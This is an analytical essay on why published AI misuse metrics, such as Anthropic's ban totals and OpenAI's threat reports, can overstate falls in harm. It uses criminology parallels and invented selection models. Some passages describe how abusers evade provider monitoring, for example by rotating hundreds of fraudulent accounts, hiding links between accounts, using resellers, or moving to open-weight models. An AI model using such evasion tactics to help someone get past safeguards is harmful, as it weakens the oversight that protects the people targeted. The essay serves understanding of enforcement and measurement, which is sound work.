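# Why AI misuse metrics can mislead after low-skill abusers are banned and deterred

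## How AI providers find, ban and report abusers

AI companies such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) forbid customers to use their models for fraud, hacking, covert propaganda, child sexual exploitation and other harms. They look for people who break these rules, close their accounts, and publish figures and case histories about what they found. A misuse metric is any published number meant to show how much people abuse an AI model, usually the number of accounts banned or operations disrupted.

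A provider's count of abusers includes only the people it caught. If enforcement drives out careless abusers but not careful ones, the count can fall while much of the harm continues. Enforcement here means everything a provider does against abuse: refusing requests, blocking, suspending or banning accounts, and reporting people to the authorities.

### From a flag to a ban

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the process at one provider step by step. It begins in training, where the company teaches the model to decline requests for things like malicious code, though a refusal does not close the user's account.

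Anthropic monitors conversations as they happen with classifiers, which are AI models prompted or specially trained to recognise one type of violation each. Several can run on the same conversation. They have to process trillions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) without using too much computing power or interfering with harmless use. When a classifier detects what looks like an attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can give the model extra instructions to steer its reply, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the model from replying at all. To detect images of child sexual abuse, the company instead compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded picture with databases of known material.

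Many kinds of abuse look harmless one message at a time. Anthropic therefore also summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together, which can expose an automated propaganda campaign. A threat intelligence team searches for abuse that the automated systems miss. It checks for unusual spikes in account activity, compares internal records with outside reports of attacks, and monitors the forums and messaging channels where hackers talk.

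Classifiers and analysts are likely to find different abusers. Classifiers check a lot of traffic for predefined kinds of violation, while analysts can connect scattered clues, but only in a few cases. The detection rate, the share of a given kind of abuser that the provider catches in a given period, may therefore be high for one kind and very low for another.

Once staff find a pattern of violations, they may warn the user or, in severe cases, terminate the account. Anthropic's help page for banned users lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service, and opening an account from a country it does not serve. A banned user can log in to file an appeal with the company's safeguards team. For businesses that connect their own software to the model through the API, warnings depend on how much violating traffic the whole customer account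 produces. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI says it aims to cut off access immediately when it finds a bannable offence, and that it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones.

In February 2026, Canadian police alleged, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) revealed that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described what happened in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers found a violation and closed it. They did not call the police, because they saw no credible and imminent plan for violence, which was the company's threshold for a referral.

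OpenAI also had a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it missed her second ChatGPT account. The company found that account only after the authorities released her name, and then reported it to the police. O'Leary did not say what she had used it for. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria so that reviewers can refer someone who never spells out a target, means and time. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules the company would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. The case would add one to a count of bans whether or not she had a second account.

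Anthropic sends child abuse material to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, and publishes the number of reports in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It also shares intelligence on some operations with governments and other AI companies. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google disables abusive accounts, works with law enforcement when it judges that appropriate, and uses what it learns to change its classifiers and models. Enforcement can therefore change both how much abuse a provider later detects and which abusers remain.

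### Accounts, abusers and operations

An account is a login or other means of access that the provider can close. An abuser is a person or group that uses an AI model for harm, and may hold many accounts. An operation is one of an abuser's projects, such as a scam or hacking campaign, and may run through many accounts and several companies' models.

Counts of abusers, operations and accounts can differ widely. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese AI developer Zhipu of rotating through 273 fraudulent accounts in ten days to harvest Claude's written-out reasoning and train its own models on it. If Anthropic's attribution is right, one abuser ran one operation through 273 accounts.

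One account can also serve many people. Somebody used another account to draft a grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus, and Anthropic traced that account to a reseller who was passing on access to more than a dozen unrelated customers. Closing it would count as one ban but cut off more than a dozen people, some of whom may have done nothing harmful.

Banning an account removes the abuser only if that person cannot open, buy or steal another way in. A single company also may not see a whole operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that abusers may turn to different AI models at different points in their work. Two providers could therefore each report the same operation, or each see a part too small to look suspicious.

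### What the providers publish

AI providers publish some results of this work as periodic totals. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a section of its website, gives half-yearly figures for banned accounts (11.4 million for January to June 2026), appeals and successful appeals, alongside the reports to NCMEC and links to reports on government requests for user data. The European Union's Digital Services Act also requires online services to report on their content moderation. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025, but only for the Claude.ai features that fall under the act. Anthropic noted in the report that the official templates do not always suit a service like its own.

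The other kind is the threat report, a collection of case studies that the provider has selected. OpenAI began publishing these in February 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted and reported over 40 "networks", the unit it uses in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). A network is closer to an operation than to an account, so OpenAI's 40 networks and Anthropic's millions of accounts measure different things.

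A typical entry in OpenAI's February 2026 report describes "Date Bait", the company's name for a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men and very likely run from Cambodia. OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. The entry covers who the scammers probably were, how the fraud worked, what they asked the model to do, and how much damage they did. The evidence of damage is thin and comes mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which suggested they had hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure.

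Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 covers seven areas of harm, from cyber operations to biological misuse. The company says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. For Google's series of reports, analysts also draw on the work of Mandiant, the company's incident response arm, which investigates break-ins at other organisations. The November edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), covers misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini.

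Neither ban totals nor case studies are a representative sample of all abuse. Anthropic's ban total doesn't show how skilled the banned users were or what damage they did. Case studies do, but only for a few operations that someone found and chose to write up. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) treat observed use as the last of three stages in judging whether people will misuse an AI system, after asking whether the system can perform the harmful task and how well. They value observation because it can reveal abusers' intentions, but they warn of selection effects in watching "behavior that is designed to be secret". Misuse that occurs but appears in no metric is uncounted misuse, the equivalent of what criminologists call the dark figure of crime.

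### The argument in four premises

The case against reading misuse metrics as a measure of harm runs as follows.

1. Enforcement removes and deters unskilled abusers faster than skilled ones.
2. Some of those removed move elsewhere instead of stopping, and those who remain adapt.
3. Providers catch the remaining abusers less often.
4. The remaining abusers cause a large share of the harm.

Therefore a falling count overstates the fall in harm.

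Bans can fall much more than harm does. In a hypothetical example, a service has 900 unskilled abusers, of whom the provider catches half in a given period, and 100 skilled ones, of whom it catches a tenth. It bans 460 people. Enforcement later cuts the unskilled group to 300 but the skilled group only to 90. With the same detection rates, the provider now bans 159 people, a drop of 65 percent. If each skilled abuser does twenty times the harm of an unskilled one, harm on the service falls from 2,900 units to 2,100, a drop of 28 percent. If some of the 600 unskilled abusers who left now abuse a rival's service instead, total harm has fallen by less than that.

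The conclusion is about falling ban counts, but the best-known count has recently risen. The January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reported 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025, and the figure for the following six months was about eight times as high. Whether the count rises or falls, it can stop tracking harm when the mix of abusers or the provider's ability to catch them changes, and its direction does not show which has changed.

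"Skilled" also has two meanings in this argument: good at hiding from the provider in premises 1 and 3, and good at doing damage in premise 4. The two abilities often go together, and Anthropic notes, when discussing biological misuse, that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor. But a clumsy fraudster can ruin people, and someone who is good at disguising accounts may only want cheap access. If the two abilities are largely unrelated, each premise may be true of different people, and the conclusion will not follow.

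The claim that providers remove low-skill abusers faster is false if they catch skilled abusers just as quickly. That is quite possible, since long campaigns leave more evidence and threat intelligence analysts focus on the most severe cases. The claim also fails if unskilled abusers return as easily as skilled ones, because then bans keep neither group out.

The claim that abusers move and adapt has two parts, and either could be false on its own. Criminologists use the term displacement when crime shifts to another place, time, target, method or offender after enforcement. An AI abuser might move to another provider, or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so no provider can ban its users. The claim that abusers move is false if banned abusers mostly give up. It would look even less plausible if abuse also fell on services that had taken no action, an effect known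 as diffusion of benefits. The claim that abusers adapt is false if those who stay carry on exactly as before. Restrictive deterrence falls between quitting and carrying on unchanged, and means that offenders continue but less often or more carefully. Abusers who act less often do less harm, but those who only act more carefully may do the same harm without being counted.

Detection of the remaining abusers need not decline either. Providers use what they learn from each investigation to improve their classifiers, and if the classifiers improve faster than abusers adapt, the detection rate for skilled abusers will rise. That rise must be large to keep the overall detection rate from falling. In the invented example, the share of all abusers caught falls from 46 to 41 percent because the easily caught ones have left, even though the remaining abusers are no harder to catch than before.

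Unskilled abusers may cause most of the harm. Simple frauds can reach huge numbers of people, and if they account for most of the damage, a provider that got rid of them would have prevented most of it, whatever its remaining abusers did. Skilled abusers also matter less to AI misuse if the model gives them little uplift, which is the additional harm someone can do with an AI model compared with without it. A competent hacking group may do enormous harm, but if it would have broken in anyway, very little of that harm may be due to the AI.

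## What a count of banned accounts measures

The number of accounts a provider bans depends on how many people abuse its service. It also depends on how many of them the provider catches, how many accounts it closes for each one, and how often it bans somebody by mistake. For any period, the total breaks down like this:

bans = active abusers × detection rate × accounts closed per abuser caught + mistaken bans

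"Accounts closed per abuser caught" includes accounts that one abuser holds at the same time and any replacements opened after a ban that the provider also closes. Only "active abusers" measures how many people misuse the model, and no term in the formula measures the damage they do.

### Different causes of the same fall

Suppose a service has 1,000 active abusers with two accounts each. The provider catches half of them, closes both accounts of each, and bans 50 innocent users, so it reports 1,050 bans. The table compares this starting point with four later situations, and in three of them the count falls to 550.

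| Situation | Active abusers | Detection rate | Accounts closed per abuser caught | Mistaken bans | Ban count | Abusers who still have an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 50% | 2 | 50 | 1,050 | 500 |
| Half the abusers quit | 500 | 50% | 2 | 50 | 550 | 250 |
| Detection weakens | 1,000 | 25% | 2 | 50 | 550 | 750 |
| Abusers hide the links between their accounts | 1,000 | 50% | 1 | 50 | 550 | 1,000 |
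| Detection improves and some abusers quit | 800 | 90% | 2 | 50 | 1,490 | 80 |

If half the abusers quit, the count of banned accounts is a fair guide to the number of abusers, because both fall by about half. If detection weakens instead, nobody has quit, but 750 of the 1,000 abusers keep their accounts instead of 500. The provider may have retired a classifier that flagged too many harmless conversations, or moved its analysts to other work. If each abuser hides a second account by registering it under another name and payment card, the provider still catches half of them but finds only one account each time, so all 1,000 can carry on.

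Abusers can also lower the detection rate by hiding better. If that cuts the rate from 50 to 25 percent, the ban count is the same as if the provider's own detection had weakened by that much. An outsider who sees only the count of 550 can't tell which happened.

In the last row the count is misleading in the other direction. Bans rise by 42 percent, so anyone who used them to measure abuse would think it had got worse, even though a fifth of the abusers have left and only 80 of the rest still have an account.

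Because the formula multiplies its factors, bans rise eightfold if the number of abusers, the detection rate and the accounts closed per abuser all double. Enforcement can also raise the count without any new abusers. Someone who loses an account every week and opens another each time adds 26 bans to a half-year total. Using a single detection rate is a simplification, since it averages over groups that the provider may catch at very different rates.

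### Anthropic's totals from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic has published ban totals for four successive half-years. It reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic 2025, published in February) and 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic 2025, published in August). The two later totals, already mentioned, were published in January 2026 (Anthropic 2026) and July 2026 (Anthropic 2026). The table also gives figures from the same pages for appeals and for child-abuse reports to NCMEC.

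| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Successes per 100 appeals | Sent to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 | 421 pieces of content |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 | 613 pieces of content |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 | 5,005 pieces of content |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 | 15,079 reports |

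The number of banned accounts fell once, by 37 percent in the first half of 2025, and Anthropic gave no reason. Other figures from the same half-year make it doubtful that abuse fell by a similar amount. The amount of child abuse material that Anthropic reported rose by 46 percent, and users filed almost as many appeals as before. If people appeal mainly when they want a particular account back, the drop of 410,000 bans may have come mostly from accounts that nobody valued, such as fakes opened in bulk. This is a guess, because Anthropic doesn't describe who appeals.

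Over the following year the total rose more than sixteenfold, so counts don't necessarily fall after enforcement. Anthropic banned accounts throughout these two years, and its published count is now ten times what it was at the start. Even so, bans could be removing careless abusers faster than careful ones. On a fast-growing service, the count can still climb because careless newcomers keep arriving.

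The stated grounds for a ban have also changed. In both 2025 editions, Anthropic wrote that it may act against users who violate its Usage Policy. Since January 2026 it has also named the other two grounds on its help page, breaches of its terms of service and of its limits on supported countries. A student in an unsupported country who opens an account to get help with homework breaks the region rule but harms nobody. Banning that student is correct under Anthropic's rules, but the student isn't an abuser in the sense used here. The formula therefore needs another term for harmless rule-breakers, whose number Anthropic doesn't publish.

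The wider wording may partly explain why the total doubled in the second half of 2025, if Anthropic began to count bans it had previously left out. It may also just describe more fully what the company had always counted. The wording can't by itself explain the jump to 11.4 million, since the January and July 2026 editions use the same words, but Anthropic could have enforced the region rule much harder in 2026 without changing them.

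### Looking for a reason for the jump

Anthropic published the figure without giving a reason for it. The company's filing for a stock-market listing says more about enforcement, but mostly for a later period. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its rules brought in 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic expanded its systems for spotting and restricting these customers in August and September. The expansion can't have caused the jump, because it came after the half-year in which Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts.

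Anthropic warned in the filing that some users could come back through replacement accounts, which would raise the number of bans per abuser. It also said that its revenue estimate might change as better monitoring uncovered violations it had missed, so the estimate, like the ban count, can rise because the company is looking harder. The estimate has the advantage of weighting customers by what they spend, though spending is still a poor guide to harm. A reseller with a huge bill counts for more than someone who tried the service once.

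The most obvious possible explanation for the rise in bans is growth in the business, since more customers usually means more abusers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17.0 billion in the third. That leaves $4.7 billion for the first quarter, or $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If fourth-quarter revenue was between $1.4 billion and $4.7 billion, the business grew roughly 2.7 to 5.9 times from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while bans grew 7.9 times.

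Growth could therefore account for a large part of the jump, though probably not all of it. Revenue is a rough proxy for the number of accounts, because free users pay nothing and a few large companies pay a great deal. If free accounts grew faster than revenue, growth might explain the entire jump.

A few abusers with very many accounts could also have a large effect on the count. *Anthropic Exposes 16M Query Theft Campaign by Chinese AI Labs* (Kim, 2026) reports Anthropic's accusation that the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities. That is an average of about 8,000 accounts per developer, and fewer than 1,500 abusers on that scale could account for the total of 11.4 million. There is no evidence that this happened, but the total is as compatible with 1,500 abusers as with several million.

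Anthropic also doesn't break down its bans by reason or product, separate new users from people it has banned before, or publish how long accounts were active before it closed them. An account closed after one message adds as much to the count as one closed after six months of fraud. Social media platforms' reports have drawn similar complaints. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) cites Urman and Makhortykh, who found in 2023 that platforms often published aggregated totals with little detail on method. The paper adds that such totals often omit when platforms intervened, which may affect how well the interventions work. The research it cites predates the European Union's standard reporting templates.

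### Appeals and mistaken bans

The best published clue to mistaken bans is the number of successful appeals. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, appeals grew almost exactly as fast as bans, but successful appeals rose about 25-fold, from 1,700 to 42,000. More than one appeal in ten now succeeds, up from about one in thirty.

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, work out what outsiders can infer from such figures. The three work at Meta, and their paper is about removed posts, but the same logic applies to accounts. Each successful appeal is a decision the company has reversed, so the number of successful appeals is a minimum for the number of wrong decisions. This holds whoever chooses to appeal, because wronged users who stay silent can only make the true number larger. But the figure is useless as an estimate, because people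 who appeal may be very different from people who don't.

By this reasoning, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026, or 0.37 percent of the total, up from 0.12 percent in the previous half-year. The true number could be much higher. If all banned users deserved reinstatement at the same rate as those who appealed, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. That estimate is probably too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal. But even subtracting all 1.2 million leaves more than 10 million bans, seven times the previous half-year's total. Mistakes of the kind Anthropic's reviewers recognise therefore can't explain the increase in bans.

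The minimum holds only under conditions that nobody outside Anthropic can check. The reversals must come from the same set of decisions as the bans, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that the minimum can fail if a company counts reversals by calendar date. Anthropic doesn't say which method it uses. If it counts by date, a December ban reversed in January appears as a ban in one half-year and a reversal in the next. Bans were growing so fast that this would probably make mistakes look rarer than they were, since many people banned in June would win their appeals only after the period had closed.

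For reversals to measure mistakes, reviewers must also judge the same evidence by the same standard as the original decision. If a banned user proves on appeal that she lives in a supported country, Anthropic would be right to reinstate her, even if the first decision was reasonable given what it knew at the time. Agarwal and colleagues allow for this by discounting some share of the reversals. In their example, a platform has promised to get no more than 3 percent of its removals wrong, and it reverses 47,000 out of a million. It has missed its target unless more than 36 percent of those reversals were unjustified. Anthropic states no such target on its page, and the European rules don't oblige a company to set one in advance, so readers have no target to compare with the 0.37 percent.

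A company can also easily lower the success rate of appeals by granting fewer of them, without correcting any wrong decisions. The rise from 3 to 11 percent may therefore come from more careless banning, more generous reviewing, or one bad batch of bans that Anthropic later undid. If reviewers misread the rules in the same way as the system that made the ban, they will uphold the mistake, and it will never appear in any figure.

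### Child-safety reports by detection method

Anthropic does break down one of its totals by how it found the material. Of the 15,079 reports it sent to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching, the fingerprint comparison described earlier, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for abuse images not yet in any database. Another 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent danger to a child. Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254.

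Hash matching can find only images that somebody has already identified and catalogued, so it misses a new image however careless the uploader is. Without the classifier, Anthropic would presumably have sent about 2,000 fewer reports, even though users would have uploaded the same images.

The new classifier probably doesn't explain all the growth in the figures. Both 2025 editions mention only hash matching, and classifiers first appear in the January 2026 edition, when reports rose eightfold from 613 to 5,005. Anthropic didn't split that total by method, so the classifier may have produced much of the increase. In the next half-year, though, hash matches made up 84 percent of the reports and alone came to two and a half times the previous total. Either people uploaded far more known images or Anthropic checked far more uploads.

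The unit also changed, from pieces of content to reports. One report may cover several pieces, so the threefold rise between the last two periods could understate the growth in content. Anthropic says it uses these tools on its own services, so it is unclear what happens when people reach Claude through another company's product.

### Recorded crime and police work

Criminologists had the same problem with police figures. In Britain, recorded crime rose sharply between the late 1950s and the 1980s, and people argued over how much of the increase came from changes in police recording and how much from victims' greater willingness to report. Wheeler (1967), in *Criminal Statistics*, proposed treating a crime rate as the joint product of offenders, the citizens who report offences, and the police who respond. Wheeler thought researchers who argued this way were wrong to treat crime figures as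 a passive record of what criminals did, distorted only by errors that better procedures would one day remove.

His example was Los Angeles, where Ronald Beattie had argued that the rate of recorded offences was high because the police force was dedicated and efficient, not because residents were more criminal than other people. Wheeler also cited the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who compared police forces in two American cities and found signs that a force's professionalism affected how many juveniles it arrested.

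Wheeler accepted that crime figures can be a proxy for the number of criminals in one special case, where citizens report offences uniformly and the police process them uniformly. The equivalent for an AI provider is that the detection rate, the number of accounts closed per abuser and the share of harmless or mistaken bans all stay constant. Anthropic's appeal figures suggest that at least one of these changed in 2026.

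In one respect, ban counts reflect the underlying behaviour less directly than police figures do. A burglary victim usually knows about the burglary and can call the police. Someone who loses money to a scammer rarely knows which chatbot wrote the messages, so hardly any victims can complain to the right provider. For the parts of Claude.ai covered by the EU's Digital Services Act, Anthropic takes user reports in addition to using automatic detection. Apart from such reports, a provider has to find most abuse itself, so the count depends heavily on how hard it looks.

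A provider also writes its own rules and chooses which to enforce. Wheeler pointed out that one police force might crack down on drugs while tolerating organised prostitution. Similarly, a provider that bans resellers or users in unsupported countries can raise its ban count by millions while doing nothing new about fraud.

The sociologists John Kitsuse and Aaron Cicourel had taken a more radical position in 1963. According to the course notes *Kitsuse and Cicourel Official Statistics*, their article separated the processes that lead people to break rules from the processes that produce official rates of rule-breaking. They saw those rates as indicators of how an organisation works, regardless of whether the rates matched the true amount of deviance. The reference entry *ethnostatistics* places their work alongside that of Jack Douglas, who in 1967 treated official suicide statistics as something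 to explain in their own right.

The count of 11.4 million banned accounts is a good measure of how much banning Anthropic did, and a sharp change in it is a reason to ask what changed inside the company. But it doesn't measure the harm to victims, since a person can lose her savings to fraud whether or not any provider bans the account behind it. Measuring how much harm AI misuse does also requires knowing about the cases that nobody recorded.

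*On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (Biderman and Reiss, 1967) describes how the long search for a measure of criminality made researchers increasingly concerned with the dark figure, the crimes missing from official records. Victim surveys later gave criminologists a second set of figures to compare with police records. There is no equivalent second measure to compare with Anthropic's count of banned accounts.

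*Deviant Machines* (2026) applies the idea to AI companies' disclosures about misbehaviour by their own systems. In some of its examples, a later search showed how much the first had missed. Anthropic's first scan for incidents missed one of four. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was attacked, its first automated scan found only a quarter of the secrets it later recovered after copying the attacker's decoding method. Both companies already had reason to look for what they missed, but a provider looking for abusers it has never noticed has much less to go on.

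## How enforcement changes who remains

The case against ban counts assumes that enforcement removes and deters unskilled abusers faster than skilled ones. The remaining abusers would then be more skilled on average, even if no individual changed. This makes the effect easy to confuse with other results of enforcement in which people change their behavior.

### Selection, deterrence and displacement

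Suppose a provider bans most of the scammers who run everything from one account but misses most of those who spread the work over several. The remaining scammers are more careful on average, although none of them has become more careful. Selection is this change in who remains when enforcement removes some kinds of abusers faster than others.

Deterrence occurs when people refrain from abuse because they fear the provider will catch them or because continuing is too much trouble. It can affect people the provider has never noticed. Selection depends on a person's actual chance of being caught, while deterrence depends on what they think that chance is. Barnes, Moffitt and colleagues (2024) describe the perceived risk of detection as integral to offenders' decisions.

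Some evidence suggests that bans do not mostly frighten away the unskilled. *Only a Matter of Time* (Ouellet and Bouchard, 2016) cites research on two samples of young offenders, in which police were more likely to arrest those who thought they ran a lower risk than other offenders. If AI abusers are similar, those who quit out of fear may be the cautious ones, while the overconfident stay until the provider catches them. Deterrence would then work against the selection effect of bans, which remove the users who are easiest to catch.

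Many frightened offenders don't quit, though. The sociologist Jack Gibbs used the term restrictive deterrence in 1975 for "a reduction in the frequency of offenses" among people who carry on. He included tactics for avoiding the police if they made offences less frequent. In *Crack Dealers' Apprehension Avoidance Techniques*, Jacobs (1996) used the term more widely, for any steps offenders take to make arrest less likely. Jacobs interviewed 40 street-level crack dealers in a medium-sized city in the American Midwest, and sorted their precautions into where they positioned themselves, how they hid their drugs and how they handled the sale. Jacobs argued that earlier research had treated offenders as passive, as if they escaped only because the police were inept.

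*The Paradoxical Impact of Criminal Sanctions* (Ekland-Olson, Lieb and Zurcher, 1984) follows drug dealers in Texas through six years of growing enforcement. It draws on long recorded interviews with nineteen dealers and field notes on fifteen more. Over those years, the state's force of full-time narcotics officers grew from about 25 to 112, and its spending on drug evidence and surveillance rose about sixfold, to nearly $300,000. The police relied on informers and undercover purchases. At first agents got in easily, because dealers let near-strangers sleep in their houses. Later the dealers refused to do business with people they didn't know. One dealer recalled that by his third season, twenty, thirty or maybe forty of his contacts had been "busted", were awaiting hearings or had gone to prison. He said those who remained were drawing closer together.

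Arrests removed some dealers (selection), and the rest became warier (restrictive deterrence). The warier dealers lost sales, because new customers usually came through people outside a dealer's close circle. Ekland-Olson and his co-authors concluded that fear reduced how much these dealers sold but tied them more closely to each other and to the trade. They also suspected that this fear left openings for daring newcomers. They had studied only active dealers, and acknowledged that people who had quit might have given a more conventional account of fear.

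Caution may limit an AI abuser much less than it limits a drug dealer. A dealer has to meet customers, and any of them could be an informer, so being careful means selling to fewer people. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write messages needs only access to the model, and using a second account doesn't obviously reduce the number of victims he can reach.

A provider can't identify displacement from its own records, because an abuser who has moved to another service looks the same as one who has given up.

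### A model with two groups

A simple model with invented numbers shows the effect that selection alone can have. A service has 9,500 unskilled abusers and 500 skilled ones. Each quarter, the provider catches and bans 60 percent of the unskilled abusers still active and 5 percent of the skilled ones. Every abuser has one account, the provider never bans anyone by mistake, banned abusers never return, and nobody new joins. Nobody is deterred, learns anything or changes their habits. Each unskilled abuser does one unit of harm per quarter, and each skilled abuser does 50.

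| Quarter | Unskilled abusers at start | Skilled abusers at start | Skilled share | Bans | Share of all abusers caught | Harm, if those active at the start stay all quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 500 | 5% | 5,725 | 57% | 34,500 |
| 2 | 3,800 | 475 | 11% | 2,304 | 54% | 27,550 |
| 3 | 1,520 | 451 | 23% | 935 | 47% | 24,083 |
| 4 | 608 | 429 | 41% | 386 | 37% | 22,042 |

Between the first quarter and the fourth, bans fall by 93 percent but harm falls by only 36 percent. Skilled abusers' share of the active population rises from 5 percent at the start to 41 percent at the beginning of the fourth quarter. Their share of the harm rises from about 72 percent at the start to 97 percent by the end.

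Enforcement works in this model, and harm still falls in every quarter. The ban count is a reasonable guide to the number of abusers, which falls by 90 percent, and is misleading only when read as a measure of harm.

In this version of the model, the number of skilled abusers also falls, from 500 to 429, so harm can't rise however dangerous they are. Even if they did all the harm, it would fall by 14 percent.

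Each quarter, 40 percent of the unskilled abusers and 95 percent of the skilled ones escape, so the ratio of skilled to unskilled grows by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4. The speed of selection depends on the share of each group that escapes, so selection is fast only when a provider catches a large part of one group. Suppose the provider caught 5 percent of the unskilled and 1 percent of the skilled. The unskilled would still be five times as likely to lose their accounts, but the ratio would grow by only 4 percent a quarter, and the skilled share of abusers would rise from 5 to 5.6 percent after three quarters.

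### The same effect in death rates

Demographers have a similar problem when they study ageing. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard developed life tables for populations whose members differ in frailty in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* (1979). Frail people tend to die earlier, so those who reach old age are relatively robust, and the population's death rate rises more slowly with age than each person's own risk does. Standard methods ignore these differences in frailty and therefore underestimate how fast individuals age. Calculations with Swedish data suggested that the errors might be important, especially in old age.

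Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, reduced the problem to two groups. At any moment, the population's rate of death, or of leaving for any other reason, is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by how many people remain in each. In one of their examples, 80 percent of the population starts with a rate of 0.06 and 20 percent with a rate of 0.01. Although both rates stay constant, the combined rate starts at 0.05 and falls towards 0.01 because the high-risk people leave faster.

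Vaupel and Yashin give an example from criminology. The rate at which released prisoners reoffend declines with time since release. This could happen because individuals gradually settle down, but it could also happen if there were two kinds of prisoner, the reformed and the incorrigible, each with a constant risk of reoffending. The incorrigible would mostly reoffend early and drop out of the group that researchers were still tracking.

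In the two-group model, the share of all abusers caught falls from 57 to 37 percent for the same reason.

A provider's detection methods could improve every quarter while it catches a smaller share of the abusers who remain. Vaupel and Yashin discuss a similar pattern in oil exploration. Over a century, finding a given amount of oil took more and more drilling, though geologists hadn't necessarily become less competent. The biggest and easiest fields tend to be found first, so the remaining oil could become harder to find faster than geologists' expertise grew.

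Vaupel and Yashin accepted that a population may be uniform enough for selection to have little effect, and thought more research was needed on how to tell when it matters.

### Changing the assumptions

The table below shows the two-group model with one assumption changed at a time. Harm is again measured for those active at the start of the quarter, and both changes are from the first quarter to the fourth.

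| Version of the model | Bans in quarters 1 to 4 | Change in bans | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 5,725; 2,304; 935; 386 | −93% | −36% |
| Provider catches 60% of both groups | 6,000; 2,400; 960; 384 | −94% | −94% |
| Skilled abusers do no more harm than unskilled | 5,725; 2,304; 935; 386 | −93% | −90% |
| Provider catches 30% of the skilled from quarter 2 | 5,725; 2,423; 1,012; 435 | −92% | −65% |
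| Fear drives out a fifth of the unskilled survivors after each quarter | 5,725; 1,848; 606; 208 | −96% | −37% |
| A tenth of the unskilled survivors become skilled after each quarter | 5,725; 2,095; 786; 313 | −95% | +39% |
| A newcomer replaces each banned abuser | 5,725; 5,581; 5,449; 5,326 | −7% | +103% |

If the provider catches both groups equally often, enforcement doesn't change the mix of abusers, and harm falls at the same rate as bans. Ban totals are almost the same as in the original version, with 384 in the last quarter instead of 386. An outsider who had only those totals could not tell whether a service had eliminated nearly all of its harm or about a third.

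Selection also distorts the metric only slightly if the two groups are equally harmful. Bans and harm then fall by about the same amount, even though the remaining abusers are much harder to catch. Intermediate harm ratios give results in between. For example, if a skilled abuser does ten times as much harm as an unskilled one, harm falls by 66 percent.

Better detection of skilled abusers can close much of the gap but barely changes the ban total. When the provider catches 30 percent of them instead of 5, harm falls nearly twice as far as in the original version, but the provider bans only 49 more people in the fourth quarter. The skilled group is small, so even large changes in its detection rate have little effect on the number of bans.

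If deterrence drives out only unskilled abusers, the ban count falls further but harm barely falls. The outcome is worse if some of the remaining unskilled abusers become skilled, because harm then rises while bans fall by 95 percent. This result depends on the strong assumption that someone who learns to hide also becomes 50 times as harmful. A petty fraudster who gets better at hiding may still commit only petty fraud.

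In the last row of the table, 95 percent of newcomers are unskilled, the same share as in the original population. The provider quickly removes most unskilled arrivals, but the number of skilled abusers grows from 500 to 1,225 by the start of the fourth quarter. Harm doubles while the number of bans falls slightly.

One-for-one replacement may be unrealistic, because nobody has to take a banned abuser's place. Suppose instead that 1,000 abusers arrive every quarter whatever the provider does, 950 of them unskilled and 50 skilled. The service eventually settles at about 1,583 unskilled and 1,000 skilled abusers at the start of each quarter, and the provider bans 1,000 people a quarter, as many as arrive. If it then doubles its detection rate for skilled abusers to 10 percent, quarterly bans rise to 1,050 and drift back to 1,000, while the number of skilled abusers gradually halves and harm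 falls by nearly half. Once arrivals and bans balance, the ban count measures how many abusers arrive, not how long they last before being banned.

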